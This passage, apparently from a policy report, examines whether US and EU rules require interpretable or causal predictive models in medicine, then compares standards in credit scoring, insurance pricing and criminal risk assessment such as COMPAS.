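Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a medical model to be interpretable or its predictors to be causes. Their rules mostly require documentation and evidence that the model works. American law does encourage explanation, because software can be exempt from device regulation if it lets a clinician check the basis of its advice. EU law gives some people a right to an explanation, but that right does not cover most medical devices.

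| Rule | Interpretable model | Explanation of individual results | Documentation | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision-support software | No | Largely | Yes | Summary of test results |
| US review of medical devices | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| US disclosure rules for certified record systems (until 28 December 2026) | No | No | Yes | Disclosure of any tests |
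| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | No | Only "where applicable" | Yes | Accuracy figures |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, for some decisions | No | No |

### Software that escapes device regulation

In American law, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress created an exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists four conditions, and exempt software must meet them all:

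- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

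The exemption does not cover software that analyses images or signals, so it excludes most of the interpretable neural networks for scans and brain recordings. IAIA-BL shows radiologists the prototypes behind its answer, but it would still be a device because it analyses mammograms. Software that calculates the 2HELPS2B seizure score might be exempt, because the score uses findings that a doctor has already read from the EEG, and the FDA counts a professional's written description of an ECG as medical information. It might still be a device if doctors needed the result urgently.

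Urgency matters because the FDA assumes that a hurried clinician has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. It cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A sepsis alarm is therefore a medical device even if it only adds a few numbers.

The 2022 version of the guidance was stricter and treated software that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a device. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced that version on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. It made a minor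 correction on 29 January.

The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same program if it predicted events in the next 24 hours.

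### What a clinician must be able to review

To meet the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends that developers describe the following in plain language:

- the intended users and patients;
- the inputs, and how to obtain them;
- the general method, such as statistical modelling or machine learning;
- the data behind the model and the results of validation studies.

The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values. These are recommendations, and developers may satisfy the statute in another way.

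None of this requires a model whose calculation a person can follow. The FDA wants adequate background information "regardless of the complexity of the software", even if it is proprietary. It adds that understanding how the logic was applied to their patient will help clinicians, but a developer might provide that with a post-hoc explanation.

Two of the FDA's hypothetical products show how it decides which software is exempt. One uses only a patient's age and average daily step count to suggest follow-up options for chronic lung disease, such as an office visit or a lung scan. It shows the doctor a plain summary of the method, both inputs, and the patient's figures beside those of similar patients. It also warns of days with missing step counts. The FDA considers this product exempt.

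The other suggests what to do after a woman's yearly mammogram, using her medical record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA would regulate it as a device for three reasons taken together. Doctors can't tell which information it uses from the record or the report. They also lack details of the training and validation data, such as the patients' ethnicity and breast density, so they can't judge whether the results apply to their own patients. Finally, they can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation.

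A SHAP chart could apparently fill that last gap, since the FDA sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. It also doesn't require the key variables to be causes, so a chart like the one from the kidney disease simulation, which had insulin at the top, could be enough.

Doctors can use exempt software without the FDA first checking its accuracy, so the exemption relies on clinicians noticing bad advice when they can see the reasons for it. The experiments on heat maps and apartment prices give little reason to expect this, though neither tested the full set of information that the FDA recommends.

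### Evidence in place of an explanation

When software is a medical device, its developer usually has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. For many devices, the developer does this by showing that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. For a new kind of device, the FDA may ask for a clinical study.

In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles on transparency for machine learning devices. The agencies want companies to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. This wording allows devices whose logic nobody can describe. The principles themselves are not legally binding.

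The FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR shows what evidence a regulator can accept in place of an explanation. IDx-DR uses neural networks to look for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, but it tells the doctor only whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist or repeat the test in 12 months. It was the first device the FDA authorised to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

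The company tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and specialists graded the patients' eyes separately. According to the FDA, it correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. If 200 of a clinic's 1,000 diabetic patients had more than mild disease, at these rates IDx-DR would miss 25 of them and refer 84 other patients unnecessarily.

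The study took place in the kind of clinic that would use the device, and staff who were new to eye photography took the pictures. It therefore tested for some of the practical problems that made a similar system fail in Thailand. But it measured only whether the diagnoses were correct, not whether patients kept more of their sight, which is the kind of benefit that London wants trials to measure.

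On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew a 2017 guidance document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports. Developers still have to meet the legal requirements for devices. The decision-support guidance issued three weeks later still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

### Disclosure rules for hospital record systems

Many predictive models reach doctors through hospitals' electronic record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for these systems. More than 96% of American hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

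A 2024 rule called HTI-1 required developers of certified systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. The disclosures, which ONC calls a "model card", include intended use, training data, known risks and any external validation. A developer could complete the card for a neural network that nobody could interpret.

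ONC's HTI-5 rule, published in October 2026, keeps a shorter criterion for decision support but removes the model card from it. The rule takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that it also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools under the programme. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14 after objections.

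The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the disclosures, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC's reason was that developers had said most clinical users did not engage with the information. At the proposal stage, ONC also said the disclosures had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

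Low use by doctors is a weak reason for abolishing model cards. Whoever decides whether to buy a sepsis model needs to know, more than anyone else, whether it has passed a test at another hospital, and may read the card only once. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, possibly HTI-6.

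### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. AI software that is a medical device falls into this group if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. That covers most software that helps doctors diagnose disease or choose treatments.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output.

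Article 13 seems to require documentation and allow opaque models, although "interpret" could be read more strictly to mean that a hospital must be able to follow the model's calculation. A doctor can interpret a predicted risk of 12% without following the calculation, by knowing which outcome and period it refers to and how well calibrated the model is. The words "where applicable" also suggest that some lawful systems will offer no explanation.

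Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but does not require them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and EU device law separately requires clinical evidence.

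Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a right to an explanation. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on a high-risk system's output if it significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but would not have to reveal every step of the calculation.

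However, this right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Medical devices are high-risk under a different annex, so a patient would usually have no claim under Article 86 if software misread their scan. Annex III does list the triage of emergency patients, so someone whom triage software placed at the back of the queue could ask why.

Hospitals and developers do not yet have to follow Articles 13 and 14. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It is less clear whether the postponement covers Article 86, which is in a separate chapter with an original start date of 2 August 2026.

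### Where causality comes in

Regulators look for predictors that are relevant and well understood, which is a weaker requirement than causality. The cardiovascular program in the FDA's example uses BNP, a hormone that the heart releases when it is under strain. BNP is better described as a sign of heart trouble than as a cause, so the causes-only rule would probably exclude it. The FDA objects to adding gene variants whose relevance to the recommendation is not established, though the causes-only rule could allow such a variant.

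Research standards take a similar approach. Under TRIPOD+AI, the 27-item guideline for reporting prediction models, researchers report how they chose the initial predictors and how others can obtain the full model to test it. They can meet these requirements with a neural network that uses symptoms, as long as they describe their choices and provide enough detail or access. The guideline has no legal force, though journals may ask authors to follow it.

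PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues published in 2025, helps reviewers judge the studies themselves. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Reviewers consider, for example, whether every predictor will be available when doctors use the model. If doctors wanted a prediction on arrival, this test would count against the pneumonia models, because their data included findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. A symptom recorded on arrival would pass, because the objection is only to the timing of the findings.

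One TRIPOD+AI item, on the treatments patients received and how researchers handled them, comes closer to a causal question. A developer could meet it by reporting that the analysis ignored statins people started during the study, as the QRISK3 analysis did. The guideline does not require the further details van Geloven and colleagues want, such as what treatment the predictions assume.

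## Could the same standards govern credit, insurance and criminal justice?

Lenders, insurers and courts also use models to predict what a person will do, usually from tables of records. The case for readable models is at least as strong there as in medicine, because people may want to challenge a model that is used against them. The rule that models should use only causes as predictors fits less well. Neither American credit law nor the actuaries' professional standard requires predictors to be causes. When people in these fields ask about causes, they mostly want to know who deserves blame or what would change the outcome.

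### Credit: specific reasons for a refusal

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse-action notice, giving its specific reasons or explaining how to obtain them. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must name the factors they actually scored but don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. A predictor therefore doesn't have to be a cause, or even appear to be one.

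The commentary suggests a way to find the main reasons that suits a point score. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pass mark is 150:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 15 | 40 | 25 |
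| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 20 | −5 |
| Total | 90 | 150 | 60 |

A lender using a points-based model would cite payment history and the share of the credit limit in use as its reasons. An opaque model doesn't assign points to each factor. A lender could use SHAP to produce them, but the ranking of factors can change with the group of people used for comparison, and another explanation method may pick different reasons.

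The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, addressed this problem in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The CFPB told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations, which lenders must be able to check. In effect, a lender that couldn't meet these requirements couldn't lawfully use the model.

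The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, in a withdrawal summarised by the law firm Krieg DeVault. A later one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), seems to have survived, since the National Consumer Law Center's library marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn but not this one. The 2023 circular tells lenders not to pick reasons from the agency's sample checklist if those reasons don't accurately describe why they refused credit. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act, so withdrawing guidance did not remove it, but lenders lost a clear official answer on whether an approximate explanation is good enough.

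### The Dun and Bradstreet ruling

European law gives applicants a different right, the right to information. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian man a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the banking-law centre CDBF, an administrative court in Vienna ruled that he should receive at least the data behind the assessment, the mathematical formula and the values the company had assigned to him. The court also asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how far his right to information went.

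The court answered in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, summarises this as a duty to explain the procedure and principles instead of disclosing the algorithm. The judges thought a complex formula alone would not be intelligible enough. A company might do better to tell applicants how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If it claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that part to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

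The ruling requires neither an interpretable model nor causal reasons, although a lender with a short point score could comply more easily. For example, a company might truthfully tell an applicant that he would have passed if he had lived at his address for two more years. This describes how the model would respond to a different record, and it could be true even if staying in the same flat would not make him better at paying bills. The EU's AI Act also provides a right to an explanation for some uses, including credit scoring.

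### How accurate are interpretable credit models?

On the credit data in Elhadri and colleagues' benchmark, logistic regression did almost as well as XGBoost. A 2018 competition organised by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave a similar result. FICO released about 10,000 records of people who had applied to borrow against their homes, and asked entrants to predict repayment with an opaque model and then explain it. Chen, Lin and colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead, which they described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). It sorted 23 predictors into ten groups, such as late payments, calculated a risk score for each group, and combined the scores. They reported that it was as accurate as neural networks.

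Rudin was a member of that team. A broader comparison was less favourable to simple models. In *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring*, Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) tested 41 methods on eight datasets and found that several predicted significantly better than logistic regression, then the industry standard. The best were mostly combinations of many models. As in medicine, the result depends partly on which interpretable models are tested, and Lessmann and colleagues did not test additive models of the kind Chen and colleagues built.

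A small gain in accuracy can save a large lender money. If an opaque model prevented one extra default per 1,000 loans, a bank with 100,000 loans and an average loss of $5,000 per default would save $500,000. But the bank keeps most of that benefit, while the applicant has to live with a refusal that nobody can properly explain. Extra accuracy is a better reason to accept an opaque model in medicine, because the patient usually benefits from it.

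### Insurance and credit scores

In the early 1990s, American car insurers began to use credit records to set prices. Drivers with poor credit filed more claims, but the practice was disputed for decades. Kiviat (2019) studied the dispute in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, using more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings. Congress held five hearings, and at least 17 states fully investigated the practice.

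Insurers argued that a price is fair if it reflects the customer's expected cost. State regulators generally accepted this principle, and after several years they also accepted that credit scores predicted claims. But they still wanted to know why. An actuary told a Florida hearing in 2009 that nobody could know why any predictor used by insurers works, and that even past accidents do not cause future ones.

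Two explanations competed:

late payments ← carelessness → insurance claims

late payments ← low income → insurance claims

One explanation for why credit scores predict insurance claims is that careless people forget bills and also drive badly. Another is that people with little money fall behind on bills, and after an accident they have to claim for damage that richer drivers would pay for themselves. Suppose ten out of every 100 drivers have an accident, whatever their credit score. If eight of those ten claim in the low-score group and five in the high-score group, the score predicts claims but not how safely people drive.

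Both explanations fit the insurer's data, and either would justify the same price if only expected cost mattered. Kiviat found that policymakers generally accepted charging people more for being careless, but many objected to charging them more for being poor.

The causes-only rule would not have given these policymakers the result they wanted. In both diagrams, late payment is a sign of the real cause, like yellow fingers in the lung cancer example, so the rule would exclude credit scores even if carelessness explained the whole link between late payment and claims. If the second diagram is right, low income is a cause of claims, so the rule would let insurers directly charge people more for having a low income.

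By the time of Kiviat's study, every state limited how insurers could use credit scores, but only four banned the practice. The public also judges data by more than its accuracy. In a national survey for *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (2021), Kiviat told people that certain kinds of data predicted insurance claims or loan defaults. They still rated some kinds as much less fair to use than others.

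### A rational explanation instead of a cause

American regulators now ask insurers for something between a correlation and a proven cause. *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), published by the state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), recommends that reviewers obtain a "rational explanation" for each predictor in an insurer's model. The American Academy of Actuaries' *An Actuarial View of Correlation and Causation* (2022) reports that this means a plausible account of how the predictor relates to the risk of loss, in terms an educated layperson could understand. The NAIC does not expect proof of causation and considers it impractical. But an insurer that used local murder or theft rates to predict wind damage should have to explain why.

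The NAIC points out that its advice does not change any state's law, but insurers had objected to a draft of it. NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers, complained in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* that regulators were adding a causal test to laws that contain none.

The professional standard for actuaries, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), is clearer still. It states that actuaries should choose characteristics related to the expected outcome, but need not establish cause and effect. In January 2024, the Board proposed a revision for comment that would require a rational explanation showing that the relationship is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but not proof of causation.

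The revision was unfinished in 2025, according to the Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In June 2026, the board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* still listed it among the proposals not yet adopted, so the 2005 standard remains in force.

A Colorado bill introduced in March 2021 would have set a stricter rule, requiring insurers to show that outside data and predictive models had a direct causal relationship to losses. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill became law that July. The American Academy of Actuaries argues that such a test could rule out nearly every model, since causation is hard to prove even for driving experience. It adds that insurers might have to stop offering a discount for completing a driving course.

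The discount for taking a driving course may reward something that makes people safer, or only a sign that they were already careful. An insurer that only wants to predict next year's claims can use the course either way. But a state that wants fewer accidents needs to know which explanation is true, because paying more people to enrol won't prevent accidents if the course merely attracts careful drivers.

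A rational explanation is easier to supply than proof, but it is also easier to invent, so requiring one excludes absurd predictors better than it identifies causes. Both accounts of credit scores would probably meet the requirement, although they differ on what the scores measure. The pneumonia team's explanation for the asthma finding was also plausible but untested.

In insurance, secrecy is a bigger problem than readability. Most models for car and home insurance are generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. They often multiply a base price by one number for each characteristic. For example, a base of $500, multiplied by 1.4 for a new driver and 0.9 for low mileage, gives $630. But companies treated their credit-scoring formulas as trade secrets, and regulators had trouble examining them. State laws may still keep models confidential after regulators have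 seen them.

NAIC staff can now review a model for a state. The NAIC's *Model Review Manual* (2025) says they neither recommend accepting or rejecting the model nor check whether its predictors stand in for race. The state still makes those decisions.

### COMPAS and the Loomis case

COMPAS, the commercial program that Rudin criticises for its many inputs, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its maker keeps the formula secret. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

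In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it. The court reasoned that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records the program used, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it limited how judges may use COMPAS. A score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must receive written warnings with it. The warnings include that the company won't reveal how it weighs the factors and, at the time of the ruling, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

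Checking the inputs is a weak safeguard when the formula is secret. In *Code of Silence* (2017), Rebecca Wexler describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner denied parole despite an excellent record. He found a mistaken answer on his COMPAS form, but he couldn't show that correcting it would have changed his score because he didn't know how much it counted. With a printed table of points, he could have worked this out quickly.

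### Models with two predictors

Very simple models seem to predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, used the records of 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They compared its scores with two logistic regressions:

| Model | Predictors | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Secret formula | 65.4% |
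| Logistic regression | Seven, including age, sex and criminal record | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | Age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |

None of these results is impressive. About 45% of the people in the data were arrested again within two years, so predicting that no one would be is right about 55% of the time.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, produced an even simpler model from the same records. It predicts another arrest within two years for three groups:

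- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, with roughly two correct predictions in three.

The comparison somewhat favours the simple models because they were trained on Broward County's own records, while COMPAS was developed elsewhere. In medical terms, the simple models had an internal validation and COMPAS had an external one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that the journalists who compiled the records had kept some repeat offenders whom a two-year cut-off should have excluded. The true rearrest rate was about 36%. A model fitted to the uncorrected data would overestimate risk, even if it ranked people well.

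After Dressel and Farid's study appeared, the maker of COMPAS replied that its risk score used only six inputs and that most of the questionnaire served other purposes. If so, the program may be nearly as simple as competing models, and Rudin's calculation about errors in 130 inputs overstates the danger of errors in the risk score. Outsiders can't confirm the company's claim while the formula remains secret.

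A readable model is not necessarily fairer. In *Machine Bias* (2016), journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher-risk. Dressel and Farid's model with two predictors had almost the same gap, 46% against 25%, although it did not use race. Black defendants in the data had more previous convictions on average. Anyone can see that the simple model relies on convictions and ask whether they reflect a person's behaviour or how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood, but answering that requires evidence from outside the model.

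### Studying the causes of reoffending

*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) argues that the debate about accuracy and bias overlooks the purpose of risk assessments, which courts and probation services use partly to decide how to supervise or help people. If unemployment predicts reoffending, for example, an officer may send someone to a job programme. But the association doesn't show that finding work would make that person less likely to offend, because drug use or poor health might explain both the unemployment and the crime.

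Barabas and colleagues also argue that the justice system can cause the behaviour it tries to predict. Someone who spends weeks in jail before trial may lose a job or a home, and may then be more likely to offend. In a prediction model, the earlier jail term would count as a sign that the person is dangerous, and a judge who relied on the model might jail them again. Barabas and colleagues propose using machine learning to find variables worth investigating, then causal methods to discover what leads to crime and which interventions reduce it.

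Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30% of a group of 1,000 defendants will miss their court dates. Jailing them all would prevent 300 missed dates, but 700 people who would have appeared would lose their freedom. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) reports a randomised trial of a milder remedy in New York City, in which text-message reminders reduced missed dates by 21%. The same reduction in the hypothetical group would prevent 63 of the 300 missed dates without jailing anyone.

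Still, a judge has to decide today whether to release a defendant, and knowing the long-term causes of crime may not help. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated that if New York judges followed an opaque model's predictions, the city could reduce its jailing rate by up to 42% without more missed court dates or crime. That was a simulation, but it suggests that better predictions could also keep people out of jail. Research on causes can give judges more options, and judges may then need predictions to decide who should be offered them.

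The prediction itself also involves a causal question. A judge needs to know the risk of releasing a defendant, but the records show outcomes only for people whom earlier judges released. A judge might have released a man with a long criminal record because his employer vouched for him in court. If the records don't mention the employer, a model will underestimate the risk for similar men without that support. Lenders have the same difficulty, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. The pneumonia team faced a similar problem in predicting deaths at home from hospital records.

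### Trials outside medicine

Lenders can experiment by approving a few hundred randomly chosen applicants they would normally refuse and accepting the losses, but courts can't jail people at random. However, courts often assign cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges are stricter than others, which gives researchers a natural experiment. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) used this method in Philadelphia and Miami and found that detention before trial made people more likely to be convicted and less likely to have a formal job later. Detention had no clear net effect on future crime, partly because it prevented some offences while people were in jail but seemed to lead to others afterwards.

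Researchers can also run a randomized trial of a model without randomizing punishments. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a published point score based on nine factors. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* reports that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. London wants this kind of evidence for medical AI, and the trial shows that a court can obtain it.

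### People who change their behaviour to suit the model

A borrower can open or close an account to get a better score more easily than a patient can shrink a tumour on a scan. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 applicants with a store card default, compared with 15% of another 1,000 without one. The card doesn't affect repayment, but careful shoppers tend to have one. After the lender publishes its scoring method, 500 people in the second group get a card. Their risk is still 15%, so the 1,500 cardholders now include 125 future defaulters, a rate of 8.3% instead of the predicted 5%.

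If the predictor had been a cause, such as the size of a borrower's other debts, people who changed it would have reduced their risk. If the 500 applicants had lowered their risk to 5% by paying off debts, there would have been 50 fewer defaults and the model's predictions would have remained correct. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) proves that designing a score that encourages real improvement requires solving a causal problem. Lenders and insurers therefore have a reason, mostly absent in medicine, to prefer predictors that are causes.

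The reason has limits, because people can misreport causes too. Annual mileage affects the chance of an accident, but a driver can give the insurer a false figure. Under the actuaries' standard, characteristics should be easy to verify and hard to manipulate. Whether a predictor is causal doesn't determine whether it meets that test.

Publishing a readable score makes manipulation easier. The risk is small for age or past convictions, which a defendant can't change, and larger for shopping habits reported on a loan application. Where manipulation is a serious problem, a lender can replace the vulnerable predictor instead of hiding the whole formula.

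### Causes that a person cannot control

In medicine, a high predicted risk usually brings more care. Few patients would object if a doctor used an inherited gene variant to offer them earlier screening. When a lender, insurer or court predicts a high risk, the person usually faces a refusal, a higher price or a longer time in custody, so it matters whether they could have done anything about the cause.

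The COMPAS questionnaire asks whether a defendant's parents were ever in jail or prison. A parent's imprisonment might cause later crime by disrupting the defendant's childhood. If so, the causes-only rule would allow a court to use it. But many people would think it unjust to hold someone longer for this reason, because nobody chooses their parents. The same objection applies to age, which is one of the two predictors in Dressel and Farid's model. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, but the court accepted this because it made the scores more accurate.

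Causal knowledge can still help people judge fairness, as the dispute over credit scores showed. It can reveal whether a predictor reflects careless driving, which a person can change, or a low income, which may be beyond their control. Legislators then have to decide which causes people should pay for, because data can't settle that question.

### Which parts of the medical standard carry over

The preference for interpretable models is even stronger here than in medicine. Records about borrowers and defendants are noisy tabular data, on which simple models often do nearly as well as complex ones, and the people affected need to find and challenge mistakes. For prison sentences, it seems reasonable to go further than in medicine and refuse any model whose formula the defendant can't inspect. Judging by the two-predictor model, courts would lose little accuracy by doing this. An insurer could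 instead show its formula to a regulator, who can check it on behalf of thousands of customers.

The standard of local testing also applies to criminal justice. A county that buys a risk score should check the score's calibration on the local population, as a hospital should, and repeat the check when policing or the law changes. It should also examine what the records measure, because arrests are an imperfect proxy for crime, just as the cost of care is for illness.

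The rule that models should use only causal variables is no better supported in these fields than in medicine. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks on employment, education and benefits, models limited to causes had no advantage in new places. A lender or insurer has better reason to ask whether each predictor is relevant, hard to manipulate and fair to hold against someone than whether it is a cause. But a probation service that wants to know whether a job programme prevents crime needs causal evidence, as a doctor choosing a drug does, and should get it from a trial where possible.
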